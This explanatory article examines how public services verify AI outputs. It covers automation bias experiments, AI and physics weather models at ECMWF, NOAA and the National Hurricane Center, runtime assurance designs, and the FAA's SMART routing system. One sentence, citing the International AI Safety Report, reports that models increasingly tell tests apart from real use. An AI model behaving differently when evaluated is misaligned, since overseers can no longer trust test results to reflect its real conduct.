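# Human verification of AI outputs in safety-critical public services

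## What does it mean to verify an AI output?

Human verification of AI outputs means having a person judge what an AI system has produced and then accept, correct or reject it. It is used in services such as air traffic management, weather warning, cancer screening, emergency dispatch and child protection. The output may be a forecast, a recommendation, an alert or a written summary. The person who judges it is the checker. For most checkers, such as radiologists, call handlers and social workers, checking is only part of the job.

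In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, an AI system that predicts air traffic congestion and suggests other routes. Specialists in Washington study its output and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). The command center forwards them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. SMART is therefore an advisory system, one that recommends an action but cannot carry it out.

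Suppose SMART suggests sending a flight south of a line of thunderstorms. The specialist could open the weather and traffic data, work out a sensible route and compare it with the suggestion, or could just read the suggestion, find nothing odd and pass it on. Both would appear as a human check on an organisation chart, though the specialist has done very different work in each case.

A public service is safety-critical when its mistakes can kill, injure or irreversibly harm people. Failing to warn people, for example before a flood, can also be such a mistake. Suggesting aircraft routes is a borderline case, because a poor route mostly wastes time and fuel, provided that someone still keeps the aircraft apart. According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, controllers keep that job, and SMART is a planning layer that works alongside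 existing systems. Older systems and procedures can also provide a fallback, which is what a service returns to when the AI fails or is switched off.

Much of that older software is conventional automation: it follows rules or physical equations that people wrote. An alarm that sounds when an aircraft drops below 1,000 feet has a one-line specification. Testers can try it at 999 and 1,001 feet, and if it fails, an engineer can look for the faulty line. A learned model has no such line. Developers show it examples, such as scans with and without tumours, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples well enough. Testers can then measure how often it errs on a set of cases, but that error rate applies to the service only to the extent that its own cases resemble the test set. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data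 Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, gives the example of a Tesla in autopilot mode that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016. Its training data underrepresented such scenes, and the crash was fatal.

General-purpose models, which can write both case summaries and computer code, are harder still to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that complete some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

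Written rules can still be unsafe. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) calls this method spurious, and the courts found the scheme illegal. But the fault was in a rule that a reader could find and dispute. Checkers have to base their trust in a learned model mainly on its record, and they cannot tell from a record of 97% correct answers whether the answer on the screen is one of the 3% that are wrong.

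### The four outcomes of a check

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the checker either lets it stand or does not.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct output goes through | False rejection |
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error | Detected error |

Two rates follow from the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects or corrects:

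detection rate = detected errors ÷ (detected errors + missed errors)

The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects or changes:

false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct outputs accepted)

Neither rate means much alone, since a checker who rejects everything has both a detection rate and a false rejection rate of 100%. The remaining error, the share of final outputs that are still wrong after checking, depends on both rates and on how often the AI errs.

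Services tend to publish a different number, the share of outputs that people accepted, which doesn't show whether people rejected the right ones. For example, Delta Air Lines said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 SMART recommendations (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). If eight of the 58 were bad, the facilities could have rejected exactly those eight, for a detection rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero. They could also have rejected eight good ones and accepted all the bad ones, for a detection rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 16%.

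To tell these explanations apart, someone has to establish which outputs were right. For a suspicious scan, a biopsy can often do that. For a route that no aircraft flew, an analyst has only a simulation or an expert's opinion. Most rejected advice presents the same problem, because the service never finds out what would have happened if it had followed the advice.

### Before the output takes effect, or after

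A service can have people check every output before it takes effect. The EDPS considers this real-time stage the most consequential, since a person can still step in before any harm occurs. But checking every output is expensive, and many services produce more outputs than their checkers can review.

To reduce the amount of checking, services usually use a rule to decide which outputs go to a person, and the rest take effect without review. The rule may select cases where the model's reported confidence is low, or cases of a kind known to be difficult. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should hand a claim to an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The EDPS also warns that automated systems often assess their own limits poorly, and that a system may detect high uncertainty but continue anyway if it has no built-in way to hand over the case. Checkers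 can only catch errors in the outputs they receive, so a service's detection rate has to account for the errors nobody reviewed. If the rule sends only half of the wrong outputs to a person, the detection rate cannot exceed 50%, even with a flawless checker.

Auditing takes place after outputs have been accepted. This is too late for people already harmed by a wrong output, but it can lead to corrections and changes to the system. It can also provide an estimate of how many errors got through, which the other arrangements cannot easily produce themselves. Auditors make this estimate by closely examining a random sample of accepted outputs.

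### Independent checks and plausibility

In an independent check, the checker forms a judgement from the original evidence without relying on the AI's answer. For example, a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result, or a social worker reads the case notes as well as the AI's summary. Reading for plausibility is quicker because the checker only reads the answer and considers whether anything seems wrong. This catches absurd errors, but it will rarely catch a fluent summary that leaves out one important fact, because nothing in the summary prompts the checker to look for it.

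In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines often end up judging only whether the output is plausible. Bainbridge was writing about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. When designers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. The operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, only whether its decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail in a disagreement if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

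The argument applies less strictly to some AI outputs than to the plant controllers of 1983. A radiologist can read a mammogram without following a model's calculations, so people can check an output independently when they can understand the evidence and have time to examine it. But the time spent checking can hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

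Other ironies in the paper concern the operator's attention and skills. Vigilance studies since Mackworth's in 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual and diagnostic skills also fade without use, so the operator who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

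### Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists later named one part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a display shows a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it.

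Definitions of automation bias vary. In a 1998 paper on pilots, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues applied the term to errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses it to mean a tendency to over-rely on recommendations, while Zerilli and colleagues mean an attitude of blind trust. The choice affects measurement, because researchers can count errors but have to ask people about their attitudes. In their review of AI in government, Zerilli and colleagues found that officials' trust in an algorithm did not always match their use of it. Some used it despite misgivings, while others trusted it but did not use it.

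*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between weak and strong forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway. Telling checkers to open the original file addresses the weak form, but a checker who opens the file, sees the conflict and still follows the system needs a different remedy.

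Not every missed error is a case of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term for cases where contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds, because it encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures when the causes may lie elsewhere. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show why people missed the errors.

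The opposite fault is undue distrust. Human-factors researchers call it disuse when operators neglect automation that works better than they believe. More recent work calls it algorithm aversion when people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. Bainbridge mentions a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Undue distrust appears in the four-outcome table as false rejections. One checker can also show both faults. Zerilli and colleagues found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected.

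### The aviation experiments

The early evidence came largely from flight simulators. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, though they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

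Results like these could not show whether automation makes people less watchful, because people also miss things without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared the same task with and without an automated aid. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

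Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, 6 events with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
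| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students in the aided group detected only about 35% of the wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions. Blind faith is a poor explanation, because these students underrated the aid. On average, they thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

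Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract says that the students without the aid outperformed the others, but that is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. The aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and lost about six on the other twelve. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a missed event does. If the twelve are engine fires and the 88 are routine radio calls, it is not.

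Results from students at a desktop computer may not apply to air traffic controllers, and many services would not tolerate an aid that fails on 12 events in 100. But experience does not seem to reliably fix the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation complacency, a closely related lapse in monitoring, in both novices and experts, and reported that simple practice did not overcome it.

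Skitka's group also tested obvious remedies with 144 new students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, and telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. They still missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report.

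## How do public services keep conventional systems in place beside AI?

Students in Skitka's study followed a faulty aid even though they had accurate gauges, so a reliable second source may not help much unless the service also decides how people or software will use it. A service can run the AI and its conventional automation in parallel and compare the results, or blend the results into one. It can limit the AI to giving advice, with no access to the controls. Or it can let the AI operate the controls until a simple monitor switches control to a conventional system.

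Much of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where agencies run both kinds of system every day and soon find out which was right.

### Running both systems in parallel

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 member and co-operating states. Since 25 February 2025 it has run a machine-learning model, AIFS, beside its physics-based model, the IFS. Both start from the same estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which ECMWF makes by combining a previous short-term forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, buoys and other stations. The IFS then calculates the coming days from the laws of physics on a 9 km grid, while AIFS predicts them from patterns in past weather on a 28 km grid. Forecasters can compare the two results before the weather arrives, and ECMWF can score both afterwards.

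When ECMWF launched its AI forecasting system, the AIFS, it reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). Its later review, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), reports that the AIFS's errors were 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based IFS for most variables.

Comparison works well when only one system fails. If AIFS crashes, forecasters still have the IFS, and if the two put a storm in different places, forecasters know that at least one is wrong, but not which. In October 2026 the physics-based models predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured Alabama or the Florida panhandle. The storm struck Destin, in the panhandle, so a service that relied on its older system to settle the disagreement would have chosen the worse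 forecast. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the European and American physics-based ensembles also predicted landfall at least a day too late.

Comparing the two systems cannot reveal errors they share, because their outputs agree. Suppose each system makes a bad forecast on 2% of days. If their errors are independent, both fail on the same day only 0.04% of the time. If half of the AI's bad forecasts come from a fault that also affects the older system, both fail on at least 1% of days.

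Comparing a learned weather model with a conventional one tests the calculation better than the starting point, because both may start from the same analysis of current weather. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), learned models mostly depend on two ECMWF products for both training and forecasting: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the operational analysis of the IFS. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned model at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) an "emulator" of the agency's conventional one, the Global Forecast System (GFS). If bad observations distort a shared analysis, both the learned and the physics-based model will inherit the distortion. They calculate the following days differently, though, so they can still reach very different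 answers, as they did for Isaias.

Both European models were also poor at predicting hurricane intensity in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI version showed essentially no skill, meaning that it did no better than a simple formula based on past storms. Local 10 largely blames the coarse ERA5 data, which led the model to weaken hurricanes too quickly. The physics-based model had little or no intensity skill either, according to the US National Hurricane Center's evaluation for that year, so a forecaster comparing the two would have had two poor intensity forecasts. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for the AI version that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. However, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) notes that the correction does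 not yet cover the AI ensembles that forecasters rely on.

### Blending the outputs

A weather service can combine AI and conventional forecasts instead of choosing between them. In December 2025, NOAA put three new systems into operation. AIGFS makes a single AI forecast. AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 slightly different AI forecasts to show the range of possible weather. The hybrid system, HGEFS, combines those 31 with 31 forecasts from NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

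In early results, the AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the conventional ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The hybrid ensemble consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles in initial tests. The single AI forecast predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the conventional GFS but their intensity worse, and WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* lists intensity as an area for improvement.

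Blending can reduce error because some mistakes cancel out. If one forecast puts a storm 60 miles too far east and another puts it 40 miles too far west, their average is only 10 miles off. For two forecasts with the same typical error *e* (the root mean square) and no consistent bias, the typical error of the average is:

error of the blend = *e* × √((1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. If the errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), the blend is about 29% more accurate than either forecast alone. The gain falls to 13% at *ρ* = 0.5 and to less than 3% at *ρ* = 0.9. So training an AI on the older system's output can weaken the case for blending the two forecasts as well as for comparing them.

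The gain can also disappear when one forecast is much worse than the other. If two forecasts have typical errors of 50 and 100 miles, and the errors are unrelated, an equal blend has a typical error of 56 miles. The service would do better to use the first forecast alone, if it knew in advance which one was better. To address this, the hurricane center's corrected consensus (HCCA) weights models by their past performance and corrects for their known biases, but a new model has little past performance to go on.

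Blending can also hide a disagreement that forecasters ought to see. If 25 of the 31 AI forecasts (81%) predict flooding rain but only five of the 31 physics-based forecasts (16%) do, the pooled ensemble gives a 48% chance, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. Someone should find out why the two systems differ so much, so a service that blends forecasts still has to keep the separate results and show them to its forecasters.

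### AI at the National Hurricane Center

At the National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami, forecasters do much of the blending themselves. During an active storm, they issue a new official forecast every six hours, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead, and have three hours to prepare each one. The newest GFS run finishes about an hour too late, so they use the previous run, which software shifts to match the storm's current position. They weigh this against the other models and the consensus aids, then decide on a track and an intensity.

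In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and building trust in AI tools at the National Hurricane Center. Staff tested AI models with outside partners before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters began consulting the models during the 2025 season, alongside their existing guidance. Some AI forecasts did not reliably arrive on time. Google DeepMind developed its hurricane model in partnership with the center. The meteorologist Bryan Norcross writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season nobody knew how much weight to put on that model.

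After each season, the center compares every forecast with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025. Both columns in each pair cover the same forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Track error, official (nautical miles) | Track error, Google | Google's track error compared with official | Intensity error, official (knots) | Intensity error, Google |
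|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 4% lower | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 15% lower | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 17% lower | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 16% lower | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 18% lower | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 18% lower | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 2% lower | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 3% higher | 20.4 | 21.9 |

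Google's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at every lead time except five days. The five-day difference was only 3% and came from just 59 forecasts, so it means little. Cangialosi and colleagues call the model's advantage slight, but that seems to understate a gap of 15 to 18% at lead times of one to three days. Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model does not hold for Atlantic tracks that year.

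Google's model and the official forecast were much closer on intensity. In the Atlantic, the model was better at three lead times, tied at one and worse at four. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecast was better at all eight, although the model had more accurate tracks from 36 hours onwards.

The official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had a higher average error than Google's model at most lead times, but this does not show that people make AI forecasts worse. Forecasters combined Google's forecast with a dozen other sources rather than editing it, and at the start of the season they could not have known which source would be most accurate. The averages also do not show how often forecasters improved the forecast by departing from the model. To find that out, the center would have to review each case and count the departures that moved the forecast track closer to the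 storm's actual path.

Forecasters chose well among their models for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. The GFS, a leading conventional model, wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching the island. Four days before landfall, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, which rated Google's model, the best for this storm, as comparable or slightly better.

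By 2026 forecasters had a season's record of Google's model and were following it more closely. On the morning of 25 August they placed the track of Tropical Storm Iselle between the model and the corrected consensus, as the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 9* (2026) explains. In the forecast six hours later, the official track was closest to Google's. Local 10 reported that, up to 6 September, Google's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were still as much as 30% lower than the official ones at five days. Forecasters' inexperience with the model can no longer explain all of this gap.

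Part of the remaining gap is deliberate. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecast track steady. A model can move a storm's track back and forth from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer to adjust gradually. If an official track moved from one city to another and back within a day, officials could order an evacuation and then have to cancel it. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had a smaller average error than the official forecast, but its track jumped around at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

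Gradual adjustment makes the official forecast less accurate when the model's first answer is right. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on 7 October, two days before Isaias made landfall, National Hurricane Center forecasters moved the official track east, but it still lay west of Google's. By that night they were giving more weight to Google's model and the corrected consensus. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the official blend did better than Google's model on intensity.

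The case for human adjustment is stronger for a storm's intensity than for its track. Forecasters now need a good reason to depart from the best track model, though keeping the forecast steady is sometimes reason enough. They still add some value to intensity forecasts, particularly when a storm strengthens quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts detected more episodes of rapid intensification than the model guidance did, though most of that period predates Google's model.

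### Keeping the AI away from the controls

Google's model is an advisory system because only a forecaster can issue a hurricane warning. Some services go further and keep the AI technically separate from the equipment that runs the service. The FAA, for example, keeps SMART separate from its radar and flight-data systems.

In this arrangement, the service sends a copy of its data to the AI, which has no connection back to the control system. The AI's recommendation appears on a separate screen. A person reads it and, if they agree, enters the instruction into the conventional system by hand. The conventional system then runs the same checks on it as on any other instruction.

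The separation prevents the AI from sending commands, which protects the service if the AI crashes, slows down or comes under an attacker's control. Staff can switch the AI off and carry on with the system they had before. The separation also makes the AI easier to introduce, since engineers do not have to change or retest the control system.

A conventional system gives no protection against bad AI advice that a person accepts. An emergency dispatch system might reject an instruction to send an ambulance that does not exist, but it will send a real ambulance to the wrong side of town if a dispatcher enters that instruction. How well this arrangement works therefore depends almost entirely on what share of the AI's errors the person checking them catches.

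A service can also come to depend on an AI that has no technical connection to its controls. If managers learn that their staff can handle a fifth more work with the AI's help, they may schedule fewer people. If the AI then fails, the old system will still work, but there will be too few people to run it. A fallback plan should state how much work the service can handle without the AI, and someone should test that figure on an ordinary day.

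### Handing control back automatically

When decisions come too fast or too often for a person to approve each one, runtime assurance lets an AI act on its own within limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed its best-known form, the Simplex design, for control software in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simpler conventional controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second.

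Imagine an AI that operates the gates of a reservoir, where the water must never rise above 100 metres. In the worst storm that the engineers have planned for, the level rises by 0.2 metres an hour. The conventional program needs three hours to open the gates far enough to stop the rise. The monitor reads the level once an hour, so a dangerous rise could continue for an hour before the next reading and for three more after the switch. That adds up to 0.8 metres. The monitor must therefore hand control to the conventional program at any reading of 99.2 metres or more:

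switching level = limit − fastest rise × (time between readings + time to recover)

A monitor that switched to the conventional program only when the water reached 100 metres would act too late. Switching at 97 metres would be safe but would repeatedly interrupt the AI when nothing was wrong, a kind of false rejection. Engineers can set the switching point closer to 100 metres by reading the level more often or making the conventional program respond faster.

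This design is strong because the engineers do not need to know why the AI went wrong. Control switches to the conventional program whether bad training data, a software fault or sabotage is pushing the water towards the limit. The engineers have to verify only the monitor and the conventional program, which are much simpler than the AI.

The design fails if the gauge sticks at 98 metres, because the monitor will never switch. It also fails if a storm is worse than the engineers assumed and the conventional program cannot cope. It does not protect against harms for which nobody wrote a limit. The AI could flood a campsite downstream, or empty the reservoir before a drought, while the level stayed below 100 metres. Each of these harms needs its own measurement, limit and way of recovering.

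Runtime assurance suits physical controls better than forecasts or summaries, because no simple limit separates a wrong but possible forecast from a right one. A monitor could reject a forecast in which a hurricane moves 500 miles in an hour and substitute the physics model's forecast, but it could not have rejected the forecasts that wrongly took Isaias to Louisiana, since hurricanes can reach Louisiana. To catch errors like that, the service needs a second opinion or a person's judgement.

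### What it takes to keep the old system

NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version. NOAA would save the other 99.7% only if it switched the physics-based version off. Running both takes 0.3% more computing than running the physics-based version alone. The estimate also excludes training the AI model, as NOAA's Kleist told TechSpot.

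Switching off the conventional system entirely would be difficult because the AI models need its analysis as a starting point. Kleist also said that much of the models' skill came from training on analyses, which were produced mainly by the older numerical systems. A weather service might one day stop running its physics model ten days ahead and keep only the part that produces the analysis. It would need much less computing power but would have no second forecast to compare with the AI forecast.

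A conventional system also needs people who can maintain it. ECMWF scheduled another upgrade of the IFS for May 2026, and NOAA planned a new version of the GFS for October. Yet the NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) warns that federal budget cuts have depleted modelling expertise at the agency and across the US research community. Forecasters stay practised in reading the physics models as long as they use them daily, but staff whose fallback is a manual procedure practise it only if the service arranges it.

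The quality of the fallback matters as well as its availability. In the Atlantic in 2025, the physics-based European model had an average five-day track error of 174.5 nautical miles, almost the same as Google's AI model. The GFS's error was more than twice as large, at 362.3 nautical miles. On these figures, a service that lost its AI would have much more accurate track forecasts if it had kept the European model than if it had kept the GFS.

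The conventional model may also not remain independent of AI. *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out NOAA's plans to put learned components inside the physics models and to use AI forecasts to help produce the next analysis, from which the physics model would start. Both changes may improve the forecasts, but they would also let an error in the AI reach the system that forecasters use to check it.

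## Who checks AI recommendations in US air traffic management?

SMART, the FAA's AI for planning routes, leaves controllers' older systems in place, so a bad recommendation can affect a flight only if people accept it. Specialists near Washington, the national command center, or the local facilities that handle the traffic can stop it. The FAA has published figures on the flights it rerouted with SMART's help, but very little about how these groups check the recommendations.

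### From data to a new route

SMART predicts where aircraft will be and where there will be too many for the airspace or an airport to handle. It draws on about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, flight paths, weather, traffic flow and controller staffing. According to the FAA's fact sheet, SMART updates its forecasts and planning recommendations throughout the day.

Much of the possible benefit of AI recommendations would come during bad weather. The FAA currently blocks off affected airspace in large rectangular boxes, according to a government fact sheet cited in ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). Storms are irregular and often have narrow gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, but the boxes close those gaps too.

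A flight from Washington to Dallas, for example, might have a line of thunderstorms across its usual route. SMART predicts a gap in the storms when the aircraft reaches them and proposes a route through it. A specialist studies the proposal and sends it to the command center, which relays it to the facilities along the route. If they accept, the flight gets the new route and controllers keep it apart from other aircraft as usual. If they decline, the flight goes around the storms or waits.

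People at each stage could catch different problems with this route. The specialist can compare the predicted gap with other weather forecasts. Staff at the command center may know that a dozen other flights are heading for the same gap. The local controllers may see that the gap is already closing. They have the most recent information but probably the least time to check the route, because they are also handling live traffic. The benefit of having three checks instead of one depends on whether the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

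If the gap closes, the aircraft turns and flies further. The greater danger is that a set of recommendations sends too many flights into the same airspace, so its controllers have to keep more aircraft apart than they had planned for. A planning error could then become a safety problem even if every controller did the job correctly.

### Who writes the recommendation?

Published accounts differ on what the specialists do. In the subtitle of the U.S. Department of Transportation's launch announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, the platform produces recommendations, but in the body text, specialists look at the predicted conditions and "make recommendations" themselves. News reports are similarly ambiguous. ABC News first describes a team of experts who analyse the data and send out recommendations, then describes SMART as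 making recommendations to humans.

Two FAA documents from before the launch do not mention a specialist office. In the fact sheet, the FAA, airlines and other operators use SMART's shared picture to agree on routes and departure times. In the contract announcement, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), managers at the command center use the new software to adjust schedules and routes. The agency may have added the office later or left it out of these short descriptions.

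Who first checks a route depends on whether SMART proposes it. If it does, the specialists are the first to check it. If the specialists work out the route themselves from SMART's congestion forecast, the route is human work based on an AI prediction, and the command center is the first to check it.

It also affects how to read an acceptance rate. Delta Air Lines reported that facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%, but this figure doesn't show how many of SMART's proposals, if any, the specialists had already discarded. If SMART had originally proposed 100 routes and the specialists had discarded 42, people would have accepted only half of what the AI proposed. If the specialists had discarded none, the Atlanta facilities would have done all the filtering.

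It is also unclear who has the final say locally. According to some accounts, facility managers decide, while ABC News reports that the command center relays recommendations to controllers "for consideration". In October, members of Congress asked the FAA whether controllers can override a recommendation after their facility's leadership has accepted it. Controllers can presumably refuse a route that would bring two aircraft too close together, but they may find it harder to refuse one that relies on a doubtful gap in the weather if a manager has already approved it.

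### What stays conventional

Controllers track and separate aircraft with two conventional systems. The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) serves the facilities that handle aircraft climbing from or descending to airports. En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) serves the en route centers, which handle aircraft flying between airports. Both systems combine radar and other position reports with flight plans to show controllers each aircraft's position, altitude and speed. They also warn controllers when two aircraft risk coming too close. When aircraft are at the same altitude, controllers using radar generally keep them at least three nautical miles apart near airports and five en route.

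*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM. The FAA made a slightly narrower claim, reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), that SMART does not feed information *directly* into the air traffic control system. A route that SMART suggested can still reach that system once people have accepted it. Data must also flow in some form from that system to SMART, since SMART needs to know where aircraft are. But SMART apparently cannot change what controllers see, or issue an instruction, without a person in between.

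This separation protects well against conflicts between aircraft. If SMART suggests a route that would cross another aircraft's path, ERAM can still warn the controller, because its warning does not depend on SMART's prediction. But ERAM will not warn the controller that the route wastes fuel, or that the predicted gap in the storms will close in an hour.

SMART is an enhancement to a larger platform, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which compares expected traffic with available capacity. According to the FAA, FMDS will become the command center's new core system and will supply SMART's data. Command center staff will then check SMART's recommendations on a platform that uses the same data. If FMDS overestimates how many aircraft an airport can accept in fog, SMART may recommend sending too many there, and the staff reviewing the plan may see the same wrong number.

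### Contract, launch and results

The FAA announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a startup, on 22 June 2026. The 12-year contract, worth nearly $876 million, covers both FMDS and SMART, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, though news reports often describe SMART as an $875 million system. Airlines for America, the main airline trade group, welcomed the programme, and its chief executive said that airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA.

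SMART began operating in the Washington area on 21 September, 91 days after the contract announcement. That is quick for air traffic software, though ASI already had technology that its chief executive described as commercially proven and in use at major airlines. SMART first covered Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, as Ryan reported that week.

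By then, according to the FAA, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. On average, each one arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That comes to about 30 hours of flying time and 14,400 gallons. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so the 180 flights may include some outside the official trial area.

These results are encouraging for a small trial, but they mainly measure benefits. The savings are estimates, because nobody can observe how long the same flight would have taken on its original route. They may also leave out effects on other traffic. A flight that saves 10 minutes by using a gap could delay another that needed the same airspace. The FAA would need to add up the delays for all affected flights, including those that SMART did not reroute.

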